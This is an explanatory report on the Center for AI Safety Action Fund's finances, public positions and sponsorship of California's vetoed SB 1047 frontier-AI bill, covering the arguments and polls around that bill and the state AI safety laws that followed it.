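# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's public positions on AI legislation

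## What the Action Fund is and what it has published

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a US advocacy organisation and the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and public-education nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-founded CAIS. The Action Fund was established in July 2023. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the most expensive AI models, but the governor vetoed the bill. The statements on its website since March 2025 concern federal policy, mainly the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require checks that exported AI chips have not been diverted.

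The Action Fund's description of itself has changed along with its work. In its tax returns for 2023 and 2024, it gave its purpose as promoting policies "at the federal and state levels" that reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. On its website, it now calls itself a nonpartisan group that wants to keep the United States ahead in AI and guard the country against security threats from the technology. This description no longer mentions the states, though the same page still asks donors to help reduce "global-scale risk" from AI.

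### Legal form and the tie to CAIS

The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for "social welfare" organisations, while CAIS is a 501(c)(3) charity. Donors to a charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the charity must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying, either by ensuring that it is not a substantial part of its work or by opting for a spending cap, which is at most $1 million a year. Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no deduction, but the organisation can spend its entire budget on lobbying for its social purpose. It can also do some campaign work, as long as that is not its main activity. The Action Fund reported no campaign work for 2024.

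This is why CAIS is paired with the Action Fund, an arrangement common among US advocacy groups. CAIS can publish a paper on AI risk or call for regulation in general terms without using any of its lobbying allowance. Asking a senator to vote for a particular bill is lobbying, and the Action Fund can do as much of that as it can pay for.

The legal relationship between the Action Fund and CAIS is less clear than their shared name suggests. Hendrycks is president of both, and the Action Fund's tax return for 2024, reproduced by Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings, lists CAIS's web address as the Action Fund's own. On the same return, the Action Fund answered "no" when asked whether it had a related organisation. Sharing a president doesn't by itself make two organisations related, because the tax definition depends on control, for instance through a majority of board seats. But the Action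 Fund also reported that it was included in consolidated audited accounts, which normally cover only organisations under common control. The two answers are hard to reconcile. It is safe to call the Action Fund an affiliate of CAIS, but the filings don't support calling it a subsidiary.

### People and money

Varun Krovi has been the Action Fund's executive director since September 2023. According to CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page, he was previously a chief of staff on Capitol Hill and played a key role in shaping both the risk management framework of NIST, the government's standards agency, and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing. Because this is his employer's account, it may overstate his role.

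The other senior employee in 2024 was Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel. Krovi's pay and benefits that year came to $293,975 and Calvin's to $132,280. Hendrycks worked about five hours a week without pay. The governing body had two voting members, one of them independent. By November 2026 the team page listed only Krovi.

The financial figures for the Action Fund's first two years come from its 2023 and 2024 returns. Intellispect, another database of nonprofit filings, reproduces the 2023 return.

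| | 2023 (from July) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Staff pay and benefits | $106,636 | $570,202 |
| Outside lobbying fees | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $0 | $765,098 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |
| Net assets at year end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |

In 2023 the Action Fund was still setting itself up, and it described its work that year as obtaining its tax status, raising money and starting its programmes. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, its spending rose seventeenfold. Nearly three-quarters of the 2024 total went to outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors, so the organisation, which had four employees, contracted out most of its campaign. It classed almost all of its legal fees as programme work, which would fit help with drafting and negotiating a bill, although the accounts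 do not break the sum down. Oddly, the Action Fund also reported that no contractor received more than $100,000. If that is right, at least six firms or individuals shared the lobbying fees alone.

The Action Fund still ended 2024 with a surplus of about $1.2 million. Almost all of its revenue came from donations, and $44,787 was investment income. It also received donated services or facilities worth $98,798, which do not count as revenue on the return.

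The public copy of the tax return withholds the donors' names. One probable donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc* lists him as the source of a $1.6 million grant from the 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the whole sum arrived in 2024, it would make up about 45 per cent of that year's donations. However, the entry is flagged "needs attention", and the wiki is not a careful source on this subject. Its *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* page gives the founding year as 2022, a year earlier than the tax return does.

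The best single figure for what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2024 is $501,237, which comes from a single line of its tax return covering both Sacramento and Washington. It excludes the time of the Action Fund's own staff, whose salaries are elsewhere in the accounts. Spending on Washington alone is in the quarterly reports that lobbying organisations file with Congress, where the Action Fund registered in its own name in September 2023.

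Those quarterly figures are rough because the law requires amounts only to the nearest $10,000, as ProPublica explains. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists can also choose among three accounting methods. One follows the definitions in the federal lobbying law, while the other two use tax code definitions, which can include lobbying of state governments. A total in a federal report may therefore include some state work, and adding it to the fees on the tax return would count some of the money twice.

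### Sponsors and frontier models

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that backs it and helps to draft and promote it. The legislator who introduces the bill is called its author, whereas Congress calls that person the sponsor. SB 1047's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. According to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, the Action Fund's sponsorship became public that May, with Economic Security Action California as a fellow sponsor. The Action Fund says in its tax return that it "co-sponsored" the bill.

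Sponsoring a bill is a greater commitment than endorsing it. A sponsor usually helps write the bill, finds witnesses for hearings, responds to opponents and takes part in negotiations over amendments, whereas an endorser only lends its name to a text that others wrote. Sponsorship is also public, because the committee analyses written by California's legislative staff normally name a bill's sponsors alongside its supporters and opponents. As a sponsor of SB 1047, the Action Fund clearly supported the bill and bears some responsibility for its contents.

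The bill dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Legislators need a test that a company can apply before training is finished, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. They have therefore usually defined frontier models by the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations, or by the cost of training. These inputs are easy to measure, but they become a less reliable proxy for capability as training methods improve. A developer can then reach the same capability with less computing power, so a model below the threshold may come to match older ones above it.

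### The published record

The news page of the CAIS Action Fund, as it stood in November 2026, had six items on it.

- 6 March 2025: a statement by Krovi on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a CAIS paper on AI and national security.
- 18 March 2025: notice of the Action Fund's recommendations for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for federal AI policy.
- 29 April 2025: notice that it had joined the American Science Acceleration Project.
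- 24 September 2025: "Why America Needs the Chip Security Act".
- 10 December 2025: "The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction".
- 2 March 2026: an endorsement of the Chip Security Act.

Half of the items concern one bill. The formal endorsement of that bill came last, more than five months after the Action Fund began arguing for it in public. No item concerns SB 1047 or any other state bill.

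The early items set the tone for the rest. CAIS Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* argues for acting quickly because the United States has "a narrow window to shape global norms" and must stay ahead in the race to build the technology. It also mentions global stability. *Joining the ASAP Coalition* puts even more emphasis on speed. The coalition, led by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, wants to make American science ten times faster by 2030, and the Action Fund committed to supporting investment in AI and computing power for that purpose, with national security safeguards. A reader who knew the organisation only from its news page would think it was a technology and security group that favours building AI fast and guarding it well.

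The scattered record from 2024 gives a different impression. The Action Fund's statements on SB 1047 survive in joint releases with the other sponsors and on Wiener's website. Longterm Wiki also mentions launch events that the Action Fund held in Washington in July 2024, with Hendrycks taking part. Its federal work therefore overlapped with the California campaign, but the current news page starts only after that campaign ended with the veto.

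The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes separately from the Action Fund, and much of what looks like the Action Fund's output is CAIS's. For example, the *CAIS Newsroom* carries the statement "Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company", in which scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders challenge the safety reputation of the developer of the Claude models. The statement was issued ahead of the company's initial public offering, and it would be a mistake to cite it as the Action Fund's position on any bill. CAIS has also run campaigns with online creators, the music industry and Hollywood, which it says are meant to raise public pressure for regulation. A charity may do this freely as long as it does not urge people to support or oppose specific legislation.

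Two further announcements by CAIS make the organisations easier to confuse. CAIS appointed Devin Kim, formerly of the AI company xAI, as its president, while the Action Fund has a different president. CAIS also set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect companies building advanced AI with the national security agencies. The Action Fund works on related issues in Washington, but a paper from the institute is not an Action Fund position, and neither is the Anthropic statement.

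### What a press release can show about lobbying

The Action Fund's press releases are good evidence of its positions because they record what it supported, when and with what arguments, and it cannot easily disown them later. They are not a reliable guide to how it spends its time and money. The most expensive campaign in its accounts, in 2024, does not appear on its news page, so the lack of a press release about a bill does not mean the Action Fund did no work on it.

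Krovi has described lobbying work that produces no release because there is no position to announce. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* (September 2024), he explained why lobbyists put so much effort into briefing lawmakers on the technology in general. He said this builds a relationship "because you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". According to Krovi, these briefings help make a later request on a real bill effective. The Action Fund's website is consistent with this, since its list of methods includes convening and educating policymakers but doesn't mention asking for votes.

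Federal disclosure reports fill part of the gap by listing the bills an organisation lobbied on, the chambers or agencies it contacted and the names of its lobbyists, but the form has no field for the position it took. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, another advocacy group, is typical in listing seven bills, including the Chip Security Act, without indicating which of them the group wanted to pass. For the Action Fund, the March 2026 release supplies the missing positions. Neither kind of document shows what changes a lobbyist asked for in private, or what compromise the organisation would have accepted.

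The Action Fund's influence is even harder to establish. In *Generative Influence*, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favours regulating AI, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI issues in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Most of them represented corporate interests. With that many people lobbying the same offices, a bill that advances or stalls after an Action Fund endorsement might well have done so without it. Better evidence would be an amendment that matches an earlier Action Fund proposal, or a legislator who credits its work by name.

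## The case for and against SB 1047

The Action Fund began working on SB 1047 before the bill was drafted. In 2023 Senator Wiener announced that he wanted to legislate on AI safety, and he asked the bill's future sponsors to help work out the details. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund described its role as "technical advising" and said that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires, a technology outlet critical of the bill, concluded that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name".

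### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its duties mainly on developers of "covered models". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on additional data, with thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

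The bill's central term was "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the conduct would be a serious enough crime had a human done it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
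- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm. It did not give a number for "mass casualties", and people could disagree about what else qualified under the last item on the list.

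Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced hackers. The developer also had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications by other people, and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could ask for the full one.

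Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

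The whistleblower provisions protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, including concerns about dangers from models below the thresholds. Industry hardly contested this part. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about it in their long letters to lawmakers.

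CalCompute was to be a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The bill provided for a 14-member consortium to draw up a plan for it, subject to funding from the legislature. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, overstated this by saying that the bill "established" CalCompute.

The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could seek court orders, damages and civil penalties. A developer's first violation could cost up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30 per cent. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

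### The August amendments, the votes and the veto

That last restriction was new in August 2024. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set out what Wiener had given up after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers:

- the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen the law;
- the penalty of perjury for false certificates of compliance;
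- civil penalties for violations that led to no harm or imminent threat;
- a requirement for developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices;
- the standard of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which became "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence law.

The amendments also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and the requirement to publish protocols and audits. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

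Of these concessions, the one on penalties probably weakened the bill most. A company that skipped its safety tests but happened to cause no harm would now pay no civil penalty, although the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction. The perjury change mattered less than the controversy around it suggested. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* replied that perjury requires a wilful false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been perjury.

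From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, called the abolition of the Frontier Model Division a sham and said Wiener had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. This is only partly fair, because the board already existed, with five members, and Wiener enlarged it to nine. But the division's main powers survived in the Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors, all subject to the board's approval.

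The bill passed the Senate 32–1 on 21 May and the Assembly 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office put the Assembly vote at 49–15, perhaps because a member changed sides after the roll call. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. An override would have needed two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there.

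### The Action Fund's case

The bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, responded to the veto the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They wrote that under the bill "the biggest California companies" would have tested their most powerful models and dealt with the risks they found. The dangers they named were cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, "automated crime", and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons. These correspond closely to the first three kinds of critical harm in the bill's text.

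Calvin called the bill "urgent and common sense" and the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". He said experts had warned that catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly, so a state that waited for clear proof of danger might act too late.

The "common sense" label had some basis, since the largest developers had already voluntarily promised to do much of what the bill required. Wiener presented the bill as turning those promises into law. The staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee similarly called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. But the Attorney General would be able to enforce the bill, unlike the promises, so companies had good reason to see a large difference between the two.

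The joint release also listed the bill's supporters, including more than 70 academic researchers, among them Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies; unions including the service workers' SEIU and the actors' SAG-AFTRA; and over 180 artists. Anthropic had said the bill was good on balance, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had praised it. The employees' support is particularly informative because many of their employers opposed the bill. The release also counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, although that figure came from a poll and does not measure membership.

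### The polls

The 77 per cent comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which surveyed 800 likely voters in May. The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, reported that the Action Fund commissioned it. Respondents read about a proposal to make companies test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before release. If the tests showed that a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The question mentioned no costs or opposing arguments, which made the proposal easy to agree with.

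The opponents' poll used a far more slanted question. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey by the firm Bold Decision, in which 28 per cent supported SB 1047 and 46 per cent opposed it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Respondents heard that the bill would create a new agency and make "small startup companies" liable for tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. They heard nothing about safety tests, catastrophic risks or the $100 million threshold.

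Wiener called this the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. The Chamber answered that the question came directly from language in the bill. That answer was reasonable for the new agency, because the interviews ended three days before Wiener announced that the Frontier Model Division would be removed. The claim about small start-ups is much harder to defend, because under the final penalty formula a fine of tens of millions of dollars implied a training run costing at least $100 million.

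Critics had also complained about the favourable polls, including several by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. In July AIPI (2024) had given respondents arguments from both sides, but in a separate question. In September it wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of the bill. The main question in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* described the bill's requirements and gave each side's case, including the opponents' warning about harm to open-source AI. Support was 62 per cent and opposition 25 per cent.

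| Pollster | Dates (2024) | Likely voters | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 | For | 77% | not given |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 | Against | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 | Both | 62% | 25% |

The September figure is the best of the three, since an opponent of the bill helped to write the question. It shows that most voters supported the bill even after hearing the case against it, although by a smaller margin than the sponsors advertised. Wording may not explain all of the 15-point gap between the two favourable polls, because the bill had changed between them and the pollsters reached people in different ways. Economic Security Project Action, a fellow sponsor, also paid for a national poll. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported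 that 80 per cent of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but a national sample is a poor guide to Californians.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024 Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which builds tools for testing and protecting AI models. The outlet argued that the bill would require developers to test their models and hire auditors, so Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped create. He had testified for the bill before a legislative committee on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan's public launch.

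Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were the kind an accounting firm does. An auditor would check whether a company had done what it said it did, not whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires objected that an auditor would still need test data, and that a developer could buy a tool from Gray Swan to produce it.

On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on SB 1047 and would not become an auditing business.

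The bill's text mostly supports Hendrycks on the audits, which were about compliance. Fortune (2024) later summarised the charge as a claim that the bill would make companies use auditing tools, but the bill required an independent auditor and no particular tool. Pirate Wires was still right that mandatory testing would have raised demand for testing products. Hendrycks therefore had a potential financial interest when he testified, and he gave it up about two months before the veto.

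Opponents also had money at stake, and far more than supporters did. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that led much of the campaign against the bill, was an investor in OpenAI, which also opposed it.

### Liability for other people's misuse

Business groups objected most strongly to the liability that the bill placed on developers. In the *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that a developer would be liable for harm from any model derived from its own, even if it had no part in making the derivative. For example, someone might fine-tune a model on weapons data that the original developer had never used. The groups compared this to holding the maker of a well-built engine automatically liable for any dangerous vehicle a stranger built around it.

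Calvin replied that the developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be liable. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would take on the developer's duties.

The word "automatically" misdescribed the bill, because the Attorney General would have had to prove a violation. For most of the important duties, that meant showing that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The Chamber also complained that critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million.

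Still, the Chamber was right that the bill placed a real burden on developers. They had to anticipate what other people might do to a model, including removing its safeguards, and nobody knew in advance how much care a court would consider reasonable. The bill gave judges four factors to weigh, including how a company's protocol compared with those of its competitors. It also voided any contract that shifted the liability to customers.

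SB 1047's definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out the cheap modifications that worried both sides most. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the bill's ban on releasing a covered model that could enable critical harm would have filled much of the gap.

### Open-weight models and start-ups

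The liability question was most serious for open-weight models, whose numerical parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download and alter. After release, the developer cannot recall the parameters or add a missing safeguard. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, which addressed an earlier version of the bill, predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. It said this would also damage safety research, much of which depends on access to such models.

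In *Setting the Record Straight*, the campaign for the bill responded to Democrats in Congress who opposed it. The shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control, so nobody would have to switch off copies on other people's machines. Responsibility for a model also passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it.

Both points are correct, but neither concerns the initial decision to publish a model. A developer whose tests showed that a cheap modification could make its model dangerous might have had to keep the model closed. The sponsors could have defended that result, since preventing such a release was arguably the bill's purpose, but they tended not to mention it when reassuring open-source developers.

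The argument about start-ups was similar. Supporters pointed to the $100 million threshold, which put nearly every small company outside the bill. The Chamber's better argument was that small companies build on large developers' models and would lose out if those developers released less, which the threshold did not address. How much small companies would have lost depended on how many open models of this size failed their tests, and in 2024 there was no evidence either way.

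### Federal rules and the size of the model

Many opponents wanted the federal government to act instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts. OpenAI also argued that AI safety was a federal matter. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, Wiener replied that he would prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. He said that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have had its data privacy law.

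Wiener had the stronger argument here. The federal efforts that the California Chamber cited were voluntary commitments and draft guidance, which bound no one, and the bill gave way wherever federal law preempted it. Voters' views depended on how the question was asked. Bold Decision found that 51 per cent thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25 per cent preferred the state. When AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, 47 per cent wanted the state to lead and 34 per cent wanted to leave it to the federal government.

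Newsom did not adopt the federal argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

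Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also complained that Newsom's office had not raised these points while the text could still be changed. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, added that rules on how people may use a dangerous model help little when nobody can enforce them.

That last reply is strong for the harms the bill targeted. Someone planning a biological attack will not report that use to a regulator, so safeguards have to be in place before they get the model. Newsom's approach suits other problems better, such as a faulty system that makes medical or hiring decisions.

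His first point is harder to dismiss. The Government Operations Agency could have adjusted the operation count each year, but the bill fixed the $100 million floor. If training became cheaper, the agency could not have extended the law to equally capable models that fell below the floor. The sponsors had accepted a fixed floor to reassure start-ups, and a lower one would have covered more of the small companies that other critics wanted to protect.

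## What happened to the SB 1047 claims after the veto

On the day of the veto, both sides made claims that can be checked against later events. Nathan Calvin, speaking for the Action Fund, said catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly" and that the bill had "inspired a national movement". Business groups said the bill would have endangered California's lead in AI.

### Whether catastrophic threats came quickly

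Calvin attributed his warning to unnamed experts, and the word "may" makes it hard to prove wrong. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a fellow sponsor, was more specific, saying in the statements Senator Scott Wiener's office published that day that without safeguards AI might "soon" disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. Wiener, the bill's author, said only that the risks were growing with the technology. All three talked about harm, but much of the evidence since then concerns capability, meaning what a model can do in a test.

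The evidence on hacking capability strongly supports Calvin. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models took over this one without human help in every run they completed, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The results are better evidence of how fast the models are improving than of how a well-defended company would fare.

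On 5 December 2026, the FBI issued a warning that comes closer to evidence of actual harm. Newsweek's "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks" reported that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. This is evidence of attempted attacks, but it doesn't show that they caused damage such as a blackout.

The clearest large losses have been thefts of cryptocurrency. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) described two hacks in April that together took almost $600 million. TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, said the attackers appeared to have used AI to choose their targets and design the attacks. A theft ten times as large followed in October.

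### The Binance theft and the definition of critical harm

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The preparation took five months, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool the attackers had tampered with. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, had several interviews with a company that didn't exist and downloaded a coding test containing malware.

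On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and began emptying the exchange's internet-connected wallets. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reported that the transfers lasted nearly four hours. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation.

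SB 1047 never took effect, but its definition of critical harm shows what its supporters meant by a catastrophe. The theft easily exceeds the bill's $500 million damage threshold, which would have risen with inflation from 2026. Binance had frozen about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by early November, but the remaining loss was still about $3.45 billion.

The rest of the definition is harder to meet. A cyberattack counted only if it hit critical infrastructure and a model either carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which contains the bill's text, defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have "a debilitating effect" on security, the economy or public health "in the state". A cryptocurrency exchange probably isn't that important to California. The model's role is also unclear. According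 to Binance, the attackers used the AI tool to gain control of two computers, but Binance doesn't specify whether the tool planned any of this or simply had access that they could exploit.

The bill's separate category for harm from a model acting with limited human oversight did not require an attack on infrastructure. A multibillion-dollar theft would qualify if the model had committed it more or less by itself, but people planned this theft and carried it out with a script and stolen credentials. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacking of the victim's own AI was new, and that the other steps needed no AI. The bill's last category, other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity, is a poor fit for a purely financial loss.

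The bill also required a covered model to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Binance's published account does not identify the model behind its tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether that model would have passed the bill's computing and cost thresholds. On the known facts, the theft meets the damage test and probably fails the infrastructure test, while the model's role is unresolved.

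The theft is therefore weak evidence that the catastrophe Calvin warned of has happened. It also weakens the business groups' 2024 complaint that the definition would cover ordinary phishing, because the theft probably falls outside the definition even though it may be the largest financial theft ever.

### The laws that followed

Calvin said that SB 1047 had "inspired" a national movement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action made a more modest claim in the subheading of their joint release. They said the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of such a movement, which suggests the movement already existed. Wiener claimed that the debate had advanced the issue internationally. State legislation is a reasonable test of the national claim.

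After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener put these ideas into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

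| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
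| Testing and release | Test for critical harm, add safeguards, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

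The biggest difference is in the row on testing and release. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The three later laws require a developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk and to follow its own plan, but the developer largely decides how strict that plan is. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that even the Illinois audits check companies against their own commitments.

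SB 53 also defines the danger differently, as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to the same newsletter, a cyberattack counts if it is autonomous. A gang's attack on a power grid using a model's precise instructions could have met SB 1047's definition, but would fall outside this part of SB 53 if people directed it. The difference matters because the FBI warned about AI-enabled campaigns, not only attacks by AI acting alone.

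The later penalties are much smaller, but SB 53's can apply earlier. For a $100 million training run, SB 1047's maximum first penalty was ten times the limit in SB 53, although it would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat. A large developer that skipped the safety tests promised in its framework could now face a penalty in California even if no harm or threat resulted.

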